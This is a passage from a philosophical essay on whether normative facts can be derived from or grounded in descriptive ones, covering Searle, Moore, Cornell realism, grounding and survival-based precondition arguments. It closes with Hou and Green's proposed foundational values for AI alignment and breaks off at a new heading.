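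Tsohatzidis has two further objections. One is that some promises create no obligation. If Tom promises to find my lost wallet, but I never had one, he has made a promise but can't have an obligation to find it. This refutes the claim that promising strictly entails having an obligation, though adding the factual premise that the wallet exists would seem to repair the derivation in this case.

The other objection draws on Searle's later work. Searle came to hold that all institutional facts involve rights and obligations, and that whether certain sounds form an English sentence is an institutional fact. Line 1 would then already be normative. Searle could start instead from the bare sounds Jones made, but he would still need premises about what those sounds count as in English.

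Hindriks is more sympathetic to the argument. He reconstructs it as a valid argument and concludes that its soundness depends on whether collective acceptance can create obligations without help from moral principles. Collective acceptance can't make just anything true, since a group can't make reindeer fly by accepting that they can. Michael Bratman argues that shared intentions lead to promissory obligations only in combination with the value of assurance, of being able to count on one another. Margaret Gilbert argues that they need no such moral supplement, because the obligations are social rather than moral. Hindriks thinks that her critics have not properly answered her. If she is right, Searle's argument may be sound, but it remains unclear what a social obligation gives the Machiavellian politician reason to do.

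### Good watches and bad captains

The councillor who leaves the poisoned well open holds a role, though he has made no promise. If village councils exist to protect villages, the facts about the arsenic seem to imply that he is a bad councillor.

Peter Geach, in "Good and Evil" (1956), explains how such a conclusion might follow. "This is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car", but "this is a big flea" doesn't split into "this is big" and "this is a flea", because even a big flea is small. Geach argues that "good" is like "big". On his view, nothing is simply good; a thing is a good car or a good knife, and the noun supplies the standard. A person who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't know what a good one would be. Once he learns that they measure humidity, he can test them, and the result seems as factual as any other.

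An example about apple grades casts doubt on how much such a result can guide anyone. Butchard and D'Amico (2018) discuss the example, which Searle took from J. O. Urmson, in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*. A British ministry defines an "Extra Fancy Grade" apple as one with features A, B and C, so any apple with those features is Extra Fancy by definition. But Butchard and D'Amico question whether a grade defined this way keeps its ordinary normative meaning. It isn't clear that the definition alone makes it true that anyone ought to seek out such apples.

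Geach accepts that calling something a good car normally influences only people who are choosing a car. He thinks human action is different because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. The need to choose is a good reason to want a standard for human action, but it does not provide one. Hygrometers, by contrast, have a known purpose because people made them for it. Foot later looked for a standard for human action in the characteristic life of the human species.

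Alasdair MacIntyre gives three examples in *After Virtue* (1981). A watch that keeps very poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably is a bad watch. A man who gets better yields than any other farmer in the district, has the most effective programme for renewing his soil and wins first prizes for his dairy herd is a good farmer. The third example, which MacIntyre takes from Prior, is that if a man is a sea captain, he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. MacIntyre calls "watch" and "farmer" functional concepts because we define watches and farmers partly by what they characteristically do or are for.

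The sea captain inference gives the least guidance. One could just as validly conclude that the captain fears whatever every sea captain fears, so the "ought" is vacuous in Pigden's sense. The inference becomes useful only with a premise about what captains ought to do, such as seeing their passengers to safety.

The other two conclusions have content, but people can accept them without being moved to act. A collector who bought the watch for its engraved case has no reason to replace it. A man who inherited a farm and hates farming may agree that he is a bad farmer and sell the land. A captain who cares nothing for his passengers is a harder case, because he seems to do something wrong by leaving them on a sinking ship. But a stowaway who took the last lifeboat by force would also seem to do something wrong, so the captain's job is only part of the explanation. In the Aristotelian tradition,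 "human being" was itself a functional concept, and MacIntyre thinks that moral arguments lost their basis when people stopped using it as one.

Max Black's example, from "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'" (1964), relies on what someone wants. Fischer wants to checkmate Botwinnik, and the only way to do it is to move his queen. Therefore, Fischer should move his queen. If Fischer didn't care about winning, the first premise would be false and the conclusion would not follow. Black's "should" is useful to someone who wants the end, but its content depends entirely on that end. Suppose a poisoner wants to kill the villagers and can do so only by adding more arsenic to their well. By the same reasoning, he should add more arsenic. Hare preferred Searle's argument for this reason. A note in Hare's own paper observes that Searle at least tries to prove that people ought to keep their promises,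 while Black, and MacIntyre in a 1959 paper, try to prove that people ought to do whatever will get them what they happen to want.

### Etiquette and authority

Philippa Foot's "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) helps explain what these arguments achieve. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what those people want. Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette do too. One such rule requires guests to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. A guest who thinks the rule is silly still breaks it if he writes "I'd love to come". Yet few people would say that the rule alone gave him a reason to follow it. Foot argued that the same might be true of morality, so that a man who cares nothing for justice would be a villain but not necessarily irrational.

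Philosophers now often distinguish formal from authoritative normativity. A standard is formally normative if a rule or role sets it, whether or not anyone has reason to follow it. It is authoritatively normative if it gives a person a real reason to comply. The standard that Foot's guest violates is certainly formal, but it may not be authoritative.

Searle's insistence that Jones's "ought" is categorical therefore proves less than it seems to, because the "should" of etiquette is also categorical. Once he has answered Hare, Searle derives that Jones falls short by the rules of promising if he does not pay. MacIntyre's premises about the farmer and the watch also lead to formal standards. The councillor who ignores the arsenic is a bad councillor by the standard of his office, but he can admit this without being troubled by it.

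Searle would not accept this limit on promises. In later work, he claims that institutions create powers that work by creating reasons for action. Tsohatzidis explains that Searle treats promises as the model case of a reason that does not depend on desire, since Jones deliberately created the reason for himself. Promises do differ from etiquette in this respect, because Jones chose to bind himself, while Foot's guest never agreed to the rule about invitations. Smith may also have made plans that rely on the money.

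But these differences matter because of moral considerations that Searle left out of the derivation. Hare thinks that breaking a promise is usually a serious form of deception, and that he should not deceive others in this way because he would not want them to do it to him. This argument gives Jones a reason to pay, and it openly starts from a moral principle. It also allows exceptions. A contract killer who promises to murder someone has said the right words in the right conditions, but it would be odd to think that he has even a weak reason to keep the promise.

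### The good torturer

Roles can be as harmful as promises. Suppose a secret police force employs interrogators to extract confessions. One of them gets more confessions than anyone else in his district, has the most effective programme for breaking resistance and wins commendations from his superiors every year. So he is a good torturer. This argument has the same form as MacIntyre's argument about the farmer, and it is hard to see how one could be valid and the other invalid. In the formal sense of "ought", the interrogator also ought to do what his role requires, such as arriving at work on time tomorrow with his instruments in order.

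A defender of functional concepts might deny that torturing is a proper role, perhaps because proper roles must contribute to human good. This would exclude the torturer and keep the farmer, but only by applying a standard from outside both jobs. The facts about what farmers and torturers do would no longer be enough, and the defender would have to explain where the standard of human good comes from.

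Alternatively, the defender could say that the torturer does have some reason to torture well, although much stronger reasons outweigh it. This seems wrong too. If he goes home early because he is tired, and a prisoner escapes torture as a result, he has not neglected even a minor reason. A doctor who goes home early and leaves a patient in pain has neglected a reason, even if the two have equally clear job descriptions and equally strict employers.

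Limiting a role's authority to those who accept it would not help. Zaibert and Smith, discussing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, contrast a person who hands over money at gunpoint with one who has a genuine obligation, which they think requires accepting that the system behind it is right. This condition separates law from robbery, but a torturer can also meet it by sincerely believing in his regime, and that belief gives him no better reason to torture.

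The village charter, under which the council ought to close the well, is like these job descriptions. If the landowner had written the charter to protect his income from the well, an equally clear rule might require the council to keep it open. The villagers' deaths would seem to count in favour of closing it under either charter.

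## Whether a normative fact can be a natural fact or be made up of natural facts

The villagers' deaths seem to count in favour of closing the well whatever the charter requires. If so, the connection between the deaths and the duty to close it may not depend on logic or on anyone's rules. The duty may be identical to a fact about suffering, as water is identical to H2O, or it may exist because of the deaths. Either could be true even if nobody could work out the duty from the facts by reasoning alone.

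Naturalists hold that normative facts are natural facts, the kind that scientists study and ordinary observation reveals. Non-naturalists hold that at least some normative facts are not natural facts. G. E. Moore, the most influential non-naturalist, thought that a single test would refute every form of naturalism.

### The open question argument

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore claims that good, like yellow, is simple and indefinable. A physicist can describe the light vibrations that make people see yellow, but nobody means those vibrations by the word "yellow". Similarly, all good things may share some other property, such as being pleasant, and Moore thinks ethics should look for such properties. He uses the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that naming such a property defines "good".

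One definition Moore tries is that good things are the things we desire to desire. Under this definition, a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't would not have to call the cigarette good. Moore finds the definition plausible at first, but points out that people can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. By contrast, nobody who knows the word "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether bachelors are unmarried. According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Moore's unnamed target was Bertrand Russell, who had proposed this definition to a secret Cambridge society in 1897.

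Pigden reconstructs the argument from three premises:

1. For any naturalistic expression X, "Are X things good?" is an open question. Understanding the words is not enough to answer yes.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for, so predicates with different meanings stand for different properties.

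Premises 1 and 2 imply that "good" does not mean the same as any naturalistic expression. Together with premise 3, they imply that goodness is not identical to any natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the test works equally well for "ought", "right" and "duty". For example, "Closing the well would prevent the most suffering, but ought the council to close it?" also seems to be an open question.

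Moore also uses an older argument, taken from Henry Sidgwick. If "good" meant "more evolved", then the claim that more evolved things are good would mean only that more evolved things are more evolved, which is no reason to promote evolution. The same problem arises for anyone who defines "good" as "promoting survival" and then urges people to promote survival because it is good. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concluded that Moore had shown that some naturalists were inconsistent but had not disproved naturalism. Pigden explains how other naturalists avoid this inconsistency. Russell defined "good" as what we desire to desire in order to explain why people have a motive to pursue what they think good, not to give them a reason to pursue what they desire to desire. A definition can explain that motive without recommending anything.

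### What is left of the argument

William Frankena, in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), accused Moore of begging the question. Treating goodness and pleasure as one property is a mistake only if they are two, which a hedonist denies. The objection is fair against Moore's use of the word "fallacy", since he must first show that there are two properties. Pigden denies that it works against the open question argument, and he seems right. The argument's premises are about what speakers can doubt and what words mean, and a naturalist could accept each of them before seeing what they imply. Premise 1 is still a large claim, because it covers all definitions, including those nobody has thought of yet, and Moore tried only a few.

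Premise 3 is false, because "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but name the same thing. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with noticing in 1970 that Moore's argument needs this premise. Without it, Moore has at most shown something about the word "good".

Premise 2 causes trouble even for that conclusion. Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts. But if every competent speaker can recognise a correct analysis on reflection, then no correct analysis can teach anyone anything, which is known as the paradox of analysis. The usual way out is to deny that people fully understand their own concepts, but then a definition of "good" might be correct even if the question still feels open. In 1989 David Lewis published a new version of the theory that Moore had attacked.

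Pigden thinks a weaker argument still works. If some competent speakers can conceive of a thing that fits a definition of "good" without being good, that is evidence, though not proof, against the definition. He borrows a case from science fiction, in which aliens see humans as a greedy species that ruins every planet it reaches. From the point of view of the universe, it might be good if humans died out. Even ideal human beings would surely not desire to desire this, so something can apparently be good without their desiring to desire it. The same case is evidence against defining "good" as "promoting human survival". But this argument has to be made separately against each definition, and it applies only to claims about meaning.

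### Cornell realism and Jackson's analysis

If goodness is a natural property but no naturalistic definition of "good" is correct, someone has to explain how the word came to refer to that property. Richard Boyd does so with a causal theory of reference. People referred to water before they knew any chemistry because water caused them to use the word as they did, and Boyd thinks that goodness guides the use of "good" in a similar way. Väyrynen emphasises in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that, on Boyd's theory, a term refers to a property only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property.

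Speakers can therefore refer to goodness while being badly wrong about it. Boyd makes the same claim about Newtonian physicists, who referred to mass and energy even though they were mistaken about space and time. He attributes past disagreements about slavery and the divine right of kings to self-interest and other distortions, which later reasoning has partly corrected. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), he suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with the mechanisms that make these things support one another. On this view, finding out what belongs in the cluster requires empirical inquiry.

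David Brink prefers to say that natural facts constitute moral facts. Particles make up a table, but the table is not identical to that arrangement of particles, because it could survive the loss of a few. Likewise, a council's injustice might consist of particular decisions about a well, although other decisions could have constituted the same injustice. Philosophers call the views of Boyd, Brink and their allies Cornell realism, after the university where several of them taught or studied.

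Frank Jackson defends a definition after all, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). His method has three steps:

1. Collect the claims about morality that people would still accept after thorough discussion. They might include that killing is usually wrong, that fair treatment is usually right, and that people who judge an act right usually have some motive to do it.
2. Join these claims into one long sentence, T(right, wrong, fair, …), and replace each moral word with a variable, which gives T(r, w, f, …).
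3. Define a right act as one that has the property r, where r, w, f and the rest are the properties that together make T true.

The definition replaces moral words with variables and identifies rightness by its place in a network of claims, as a detective might identify a burglar as whoever broke the window, knew the dog and sold the silver. It leaves open which property occupies that place. The definition is far too complicated for speakers to see at a glance that it is correct, so Jackson would expect Moore's question to be open. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* notes that philosophers agree that Moore's test fails against some forms of naturalism, but often still endorse it against definitions like Jackson's.

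### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants speak something very like English and call the liquid "water". Most people judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H2O. If an Earthling points at a glass of XYZ and denies that it is "water", he is not disagreeing with a twin who calls it "water". The causal theory explains this, because different liquids regulate the use of the two words.

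In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) used this kind of story to argue against Boyd. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" as we do, to evaluate acts, settle what to do and criticise one another. Suppose that the property that regulates our use of "good" on Earth is maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to a rule that one could will as a universal law. An Earthling might then call it "good" to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin might deny that it is "good". The causal theory implies that the two are talking about different properties, as in the case of water, but Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that they disagree about one subject.

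*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) explains why the Moral Twin Earth story matters beyond the philosophy of language. Naturalists claim that natural facts settle the moral facts. But if the story is right, a naturalist theory that gives "good" a definite reference will make moral facts differ between worlds whose relevant natural facts are the same.

Väyrynen replies that the story leaves out Boyd's condition about truth. If further reasoning would lead the two communities to agree, their words probably refer to the same property after all, and they merely have competing theories of it. If it wouldn't, and neither bias nor luck explains why, they must differ in some deeper way. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in one community's life, or one community began with many more false beliefs about goodness, or its methods of reasoning are less reliable. Väyrynen argues that once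 the story includes such a difference, it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same property.

This is a good defence of Boyd's theory of reference, but it doesn't explain how the two communities can disagree if they never converge. One may be talking about goodness and the other about something else, yet they would still be quarrelling about whether to kill the innocent person. One response, which Väyrynen mentions, is that people can disagree without using their words for the same property. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), David Merli argues that the example loses its force when described fully, but he also offers naturalists a compromise. They could keep their account of moral judgments and treat the last "ought" before action as an expression of attitude. The quarrel would then be real, but naturalists would have to accept the non-cognitivists' view of the "ought"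 that finally settles what to do.

When David Copp tried to defend naturalism against Horgan and Timmons's argument, they replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that his efforts only made the difficulty plainer. They later extended the argument to Jackson, whose definition seems to give "right" a different meaning in a community whose considered morality differs enough from ours. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for this kind of naturalism. Horgan and Timmons's argument is about how words get their reference. Even if it succeeds, it does not show that goodness isn't a natural property, though it may leave naturalists unable to explain how anyone manages to talk about goodness.

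### Why covariation is not explanation

Naturalists and non-naturalists can agree that moral facts depend on natural ones at least in the sense that two situations cannot differ normatively without also differing descriptively. This relation is called supervenience. For example, if two villages are exactly alike in their wells, people, laws and histories, and in everything around them, it would be absurd to think that one council ought to close its well and the other need not.

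Supervenience only rules out certain combinations of facts, and does not imply that the descriptive facts explain the normative ones. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 also supervenes on the arsenic in the well, because 2 + 2 could not equal anything else, but the arsenic does not explain why 2 + 2 = 4. In a better-known example from Kit Fine, necessarily, Socrates exists if and only if the set whose only member is Socrates exists. Yet it is natural to think that the set exists because Socrates does, and very odd to think that he exists because the set does.

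Metaphysical grounding is meant to capture this "because". It runs in one direction, and no fact grounds itself. Facts fully ground another fact if they are enough to explain why it holds, and a partial ground is one part of a full ground. The fact that it is raining fully grounds the fact that it is raining or snowing, but only partly grounds the fact that it is raining and cold. Most philosophers who use the idea also think that whenever a full ground holds, the fact it grounds must hold too.

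Jackson uses supervenience to argue that rightness is a natural property. Suppose we had a complete natural description of every possible right act and joined these descriptions with "or". Given supervenience, the resulting description would fit all the right acts in every possible world and no others. Jackson holds that properties which necessarily belong to the same things are the same property, so he concludes that rightness is the property this description picks out. That principle is doubtful, because having three equal sides and having three equal angles seem to be two properties, even though any triangle with one must have the other.

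A non-naturalist who rejects that step still has to explain how normative facts are connected with natural facts. J. L. Mackie thought that if there were objective moral facts, this connection would be deeply strange. Horgan and Timmons argue that supervenience should always have an explanation. Naturalists have one, since a duty that is itself a fact about suffering can't vary while the suffering stays the same. If duties are facts of another kind, it is less clear why they should vary only when the natural facts do.

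### What grounds the council's duty

The four facts about the well can't fully ground the council's duty. If closing the well would also flood the next village and drown everyone in it, all four could still be true, but the council would have no duty to close it. A full ground might therefore need to include the fact that closing the well does no such harm. Jonathan Dancy would instead distinguish what favours an act from the conditions that enable it to do so. On his view, only the deaths from the well favour closing it, and the absence of a flood is an enabling condition.

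Philosophers disagree more about whether the ground must include a moral principle. Let (B\*) be a careful version of (B): the council ought to take any measure that prevents deaths, is cheap and wrongs nobody. On one view, the natural facts ground the duty by themselves, and (B\*) merely sums up a pattern in many such cases. If a villager asks why the council ought to act, "because people will die" sounds like a complete answer. On the other view, the natural facts ground the duty only together with (B\*). David Enoch supports this view in "How Principles Ground" (2019) by comparing moral principles to laws. A woman owes a certain amount of tax because of both her income and the tax law. Without the law, she would owe no tax on the same income.

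The second view agrees with Barry Maguire's version of Hume's law, on which non-ethical facts are never enough to ground an ethical fact. Prior's trick shows that this thesis, too, must be limited to facts like the council's duty, rather than covering every fact we can state with an "ought". A true "either … or" statement holds because of whichever half is true, so the fact that the English drink tea is enough to ground (M), that either they do or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

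Fine and Gideon Rosen have a more radical reason to doubt that the natural facts are enough. Both think that moral principles may hold with a normative necessity that falls short of metaphysical necessity. It would then be metaphysically possible, though not normatively possible, for the council to have no duty even if the arsenic and the deaths were the same. If full grounds metaphysically necessitate what they ground, the natural facts can't be a full ground of the duty. Many philosophers find this view hard to accept because it also denies the strongest form of supervenience. The two identical villages would always be morally alike within one world, because the same principles apply to both, but an identical village in another possible world might be subject to different principles.

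Selim Berker's "The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles" (2019) raises a problem for the view that principles are among the grounds. To explain anything, a principle must mean that certain acts are duties *because* they prevent deaths, are cheap and wrong nobody, not just that such acts are always duties. If those features are the whole explanation, the principle adds nothing to it. If the explanation also needs the principle, those features are not the whole explanation, and the principle is false.

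Fine's distinction between metaphysical grounding and a separate, normative kind may help. The deaths might fully ground the duty in the normative sense, which is all that the principle means, while the deaths and the principle together ground it in the metaphysical sense. The tax case suggests something similar. An accountant explaining the debt lists only the woman's income and allowances, while a political theorist also mentions the law. But needing two kinds of "because" is a real disadvantage, and defenders of the simpler view can reply that they need only one.

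If the principle does belong among the grounds, the descriptive facts still matter, because without the deaths there would be no duty, but they are not enough by themselves. The principle is also normative, so we can ask what grounds it. Either something descriptive fully grounds it, which is hard to square with the reasons for including it, or at least one normative fact has no purely descriptive ground. A naturalist avoids this choice by holding that the duty is identical to a fact about suffering. That fact does not ground the duty, because no fact grounds itself, but the arsenic and the deaths can ground the duty in the ordinary way that they ground any fact about suffering.

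### Connection without identity

Oddie (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy and Entanglement*, argues that a non-naturalist does not have to keep normative and natural facts entirely apart. He uses "entails" in a broad sense, on which one proposition entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance where the first is. Derivability, by contrast, depends on a system of rules. If water could not have been anything other than H2O, "there is water in the glass" entails "there is H2O in the glass" in this sense, but the rules of ordinary logic do not allow us to derive one from the other.

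If naturalism is true, every moral truth has a natural fact that makes it true, so natural propositions entail moral ones. Oddie points out that some such entailments can hold even if moral facts are not natural facts. He calls this entanglement and constructs an example.

Suppose Charles has exactly one desire, that the actual natural state of the world not be good. According to an outlandish moral theory, a natural state is good if and only if more of Charles's desires are satisfied in it than not. If this theory is true, is the actual natural state of the world good?

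- If it is not good, Charles's only desire is satisfied. According to the theory, the state is then good.
- If it is good, his only desire is unsatisfied. According to the theory, the state is then not good.

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so the theory must be false in any circumstance where Charles has this one desire. His having the desire is a psychological fact, which Oddie classes as purely natural. The claim that the theory is false is purely normative, because the theory concerns only which natural states are good. So a purely natural proposition entails a purely normative one. Oddie thinks philosophers missed this because their formal systems usually leave out attitudes towards what is good.

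One objection is that desire may not be purely natural, since some philosophers think that to desire something is for it to appear good. Oddie replies that the argument also works with belief. If Charles's only belief is that the state of the world is not good, this rules out a theory on which a state is good if and only if all the beliefs he has in that state are true. Another objection grants that the entailment holds metaphysically but denies that it holds conceptually. Oddie takes the minority position of rejecting this distinction. The example also resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and a critic might blame the contradiction on the circular desire instead of the theory.

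Even if the proof works, it excludes only a theory that nobody holds, and it does not help the council. It is interesting because it does not assume naturalism. Non-naturalists who accept the strongest form of supervenience are already committed to much more than it proves. They hold that a complete natural description of the world entails, in Oddie's broad sense, every normative truth about it, although normative facts are still not natural facts. Oddie thinks non-naturalists should welcome some connection between the natural and the normative, because if natural facts had no bearing on what is good, it would be hard to see how we could find out what is good.

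### Which facts do the grounding

If the deaths ground the duty, with or without a principle, the callous councillor is wrong even though he does not contradict himself. Someone in 1700 who insisted that water is an element would also have been wrong without being inconsistent. Descriptive facts may therefore ground normative facts even if nobody can derive the normative facts from the descriptive ones. Someone who claims that human survival grounds standards of conduct does not need a proof that would convince the councillor.

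They do need a reason to choose survival. The landowner will lose income if the council closes the well, and this is as much a descriptive fact as the presence of arsenic. It might ground a claim to compensation, a duty to leave the well open, or nothing. Supervenience is compatible with all three, and so is every view about the role of principles. Boyd would look for the answer in what satisfies human needs and Jackson in what people would agree on after thorough discussion, but both starting points already favour some facts over others. The case for survival has to come from something particular to survival, such as the fact that the dead can't pursue or value anything.

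## Survival, security and need as conditions of everything else

Precondition arguments try to show why survival matters in a way that the landowner's income does not. Their general form is:

1. Nobody can value or pursue anything unless X holds.
2. People do value and pursue things.
3. Therefore, people ought to secure X.

X might be survival, physical security, or food and clean water. The argument is invalid as it stands, because (1) and (2) show only that X already holds, at least for the people doing the valuing. Reaching (3) takes a bridge principle, and a natural one is that if something is worth pursuing, people ought to secure whatever it requires. But then (2) must claim that some of the things people value are worth valuing, not just that people value them.

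This bridge principle is also too strong. Curing diseases is worth doing, and a doctor can't cure a disease unless somebody has it, but nobody ought to make sure that people fall ill. Prior raised a similar puzzle, which logicians call the Good Samaritan paradox. The Samaritan ought to help the man robbers wounded, but it doesn't follow that there ought to have been a robbery. A better principle would cover the means to worthwhile ends but exclude the misfortunes that some of those ends are meant to remedy.

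Survival is a means to nearly everything, including evil, and only the living suffer. A pessimist who thinks that human lives contain more suffering than good could accept (1) and still conclude that it would be better if X failed. So the argument also assumes that what people do with their lives is, on the whole, worth the suffering they go through.

A more modest version resembles Black's chess example, in which Fischer should move his queen because he wants checkmate. Almost every goal requires staying alive for a while, so almost everyone should protect their own life, whatever else they want. This is survival's real advantage over the landowner's income. But this argument gives each villager a reason to avoid the well without yet giving the council a reason to close it.

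### What social life requires

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart explicitly assumes that people aim to survive. He bases this on the contingent fact that most people, most of the time, want to go on living, and he rejects the older view that nature sets survival as the proper end of human beings, as maturity might seem to be the proper end of an acorn. He thinks anyone who asks how people should live together has to assume this aim, because the question isn't about how to run "a suicide club". Given the aim, five truisms supply reasons for certain rules, which he calls the minimum content of natural law.

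| Truism | What it gives people reason to have | How things might have been different |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily hurt one another | Rules against killing and violence | People with shells, like some animals, would have less need of such rules |
| People are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep | A system of mutual restraint | Giants might gain more from attacking others than from compromise |
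| People care about others only to a limited extent | Rules of restraint that people need and are able to keep | Angels would not need the rules, and devils would not keep them |
| Food and shelter are scarce and take work | Some form of property, and promises to make trade and joint work possible | People who drew food from the air, as plants do, could manage without property |
| Foresight and willpower are limited | Organised punishment for those who break the rules | People who always saw and followed their long-term interests could rely on voluntary cooperation |

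Hart distinguishes these reasons from mere causes. Human vulnerability gives people who want to live a reason to adopt a rule against killing. Psychologists might also discover that a society can't maintain a moral code unless parents feed their infants in a certain way, but such feeding would help cause the code without being anyone's reason for having one.

The argument is convincing, and it also explains why societies recognise promises in the first place, which Searle's derivation did not. But the rules it supports may protect very few people. Hart emphasises that a society can survive without protecting everyone in it, as slave-owning societies did, and he mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as more recent parallels. Rulers need only enough willing supporters to coerce everyone else, and although the five truisms give those supporters a reason not to kill one another, they give them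 no reason to free their slaves.

### Why there should be people at all

Hart takes it for granted that people want to live. The philosopher Hans Jonas asked whether humanity also has a duty to continue. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, revises Kant's categorical imperative for an age in which technology could end human life. As quoted in The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), the revised imperative requires people to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Kant had asked how rational beings should act, given that they exist. Jonas thought that a prior duty requires that such beings exist. He considered it open to discussion whether an individual may commit suicide, but he denied that humanity as a whole may do so.

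One of Jonas's reasons is that responsibility would vanish along with the beings who can bear it. This precondition argument has the usual gap, because a person could agree that responsibility would vanish and not mind. Jonas thought neutral facts could not close the gap. According to Theis's *The Ethics of Responsibility* (2019), he held that only metaphysics could ground an "ought" in an "is". The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes this metaphysics as a new theory of nature in which values are objective. Jonas's favourite illustration was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the people nearby to take care of it.

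On Jonas's view, a purely descriptive account of a living thing leaves something out, so he offers little help to someone who wants to start from survival as a plain fact, such as how many people are alive. The word "genuine" adds a further requirement, since The Transnational explains genuine human life in terms of autonomy and dignity, which a species could lose without dying out.

### Rights and needs

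Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) applies the precondition argument to rights. His right to security protects people from murder, torture, rape and assault. His right to subsistence, as Reason's *Wrong about Rights* reports in a hostile review, covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out the argument for subsistence in roughly these steps:

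1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and nobody can enjoy it without enjoying a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
2. Everyone has some rights, such as the right not to be a victim of torture.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without enjoying subsistence.
4. Therefore, everyone has a right to subsistence.

In Shue's sense, people enjoy something when they have a social guarantee of it against standard threats. A man does not enjoy security if anyone could attack him with impunity, even if nobody has yet. Shue defends the third step by pointing out that starving people are vulnerable to coercion and might even agree to limited torture in exchange for food.

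Critics reply that a state could ban such bargains, and a starving person would then be safe from torture. Elizabeth Ashford answers that the ban would make the starving person worse off, because she would only have considered the bargain if hunger was worse than the torture. Similarly, a ban on child labour may leave the children hungry. Thomas Pogge offers a different counterexample, a kidnap victim whose captors beat and starve him but who still enjoys his right not to be arbitrarily deprived of his nationality. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, responds that the victim has his nationality but does not enjoy it *as a right*.

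Tomalty finds Ashford's defence of the third step persuasive but rejects the first. The right against torture may require only that nobody tortures anyone. A right to be safe from torture requires other people's help. Tomalty follows Onora O'Neill in holding that people have a right to help only if someone in particular owes it to them. No individual can help all the world's poor, so it isn't clear whom a starving person has a claim against. Institutions such as the village council can solve this problem by assigning duties, and Tomalty thinks the argument does support a legal right to subsistence.

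Shue's second step is already normative. He argues from the value of some rights to the value of food and water, so a person who believes in no rights can ignore his argument. A defender can reply that almost everyone believes in some rights. Many political leaders support free speech but regard food as a matter for charity, and Shue gives them a reason to change their minds. This is a good reply if the aim is to persuade people, but it gives up the claim that facts about hunger are enough to ground a right to food.

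Some philosophers try to get further by starting from needs, without assuming any rights. Many needs depend on a person's goals, like Fischer's need to move his queen, but David Wiggins argued in "Claims of Need" (1985) that some do not. Roughly, a person needs something in this absolute sense if she will be harmed without it in every realistic and acceptable way things could turn out. The villagers need clean water in this sense, whatever their goals and whether or not they know about the arsenic. The political theorist David Miller defines needs in a similar way and grounds human rights in them.

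In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough identify two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, and argue that people can't take a full part in any form of social life without them. They also list eleven things that serve these needs in every culture, including clean water, housing, security in childhood and basic education. They argue further that a society which imposes duties on people must let them have what they need to carry out those duties. This argument, like Shue's, starts from a normative premise.

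All these theories rely on harm. If "harm" means something bad for a person, the theories have an evaluative premise, and Hart noted that words like "harm" and "need" both describe and evaluate. Doyal and Gough make harm more measurable by defining serious harm as a severe loss of the ability to participate in society. But a hermit who loses this ability may not think he has lost anything worth having.

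### Five values for AI

In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green use a precondition argument to decide what values AI systems should have. Developers often aim for systems that are helpful, harmless and honest, but Hou and Green object that these words mean little until someone specifies what counts as help or harm. They propose five values, each of which is something humanity needs in order to continue:

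1. Survival, which requires food, shelter, health care and protection from disasters.
2. Sustainable intergenerational existence, which requires people to have children and protect the environment.
3. Society, because people depend on others when they are young or ill, and for most of what they use.
4. Education, because experts die and younger people must replace them.
5. Truth, or at least beliefs that are true enough to live by.

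Hou and Green regard the five values as a network in which each depends on the others. The second and fourth are long-term counterparts of the first and third, so they accept that the list could be reduced to three, or even to one, as Jonas did. The values apply to groups, so not everyone has to have children, and some people may die in a war to protect others. Hou and Green also find support for the list in Aristotle, Confucius, the United Nations' development goals and the principles of five technology companies, although none of the companies mentions education. Like the survey of the villagers, this support is evidence of what people endorse.

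In Hou and Green's account, the foundational values lead to mid-level principles, which lead to action-guiding principles for a machine, of the form "in X situation, do Y". For example, a harmless system would not threaten any of the five values, and honesty would yield the rule "Do not lie". Hou and Green leave the most specific principles to organisations, which are supposed to develop careful procedures for generating them.

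Most of the difficult choices lie in those last steps. Suppose a lonely man wants to talk to a chatbot all day. The conversations might keep him alive through a bad winter, but they might also isolate him further. The list includes both considerations but does not rank them. Hou and Green expect societies to interpret the values differently, and they leave open whether one AI system could be aligned with people whose interpretations conflict.

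### Is it absurd to value extinction?

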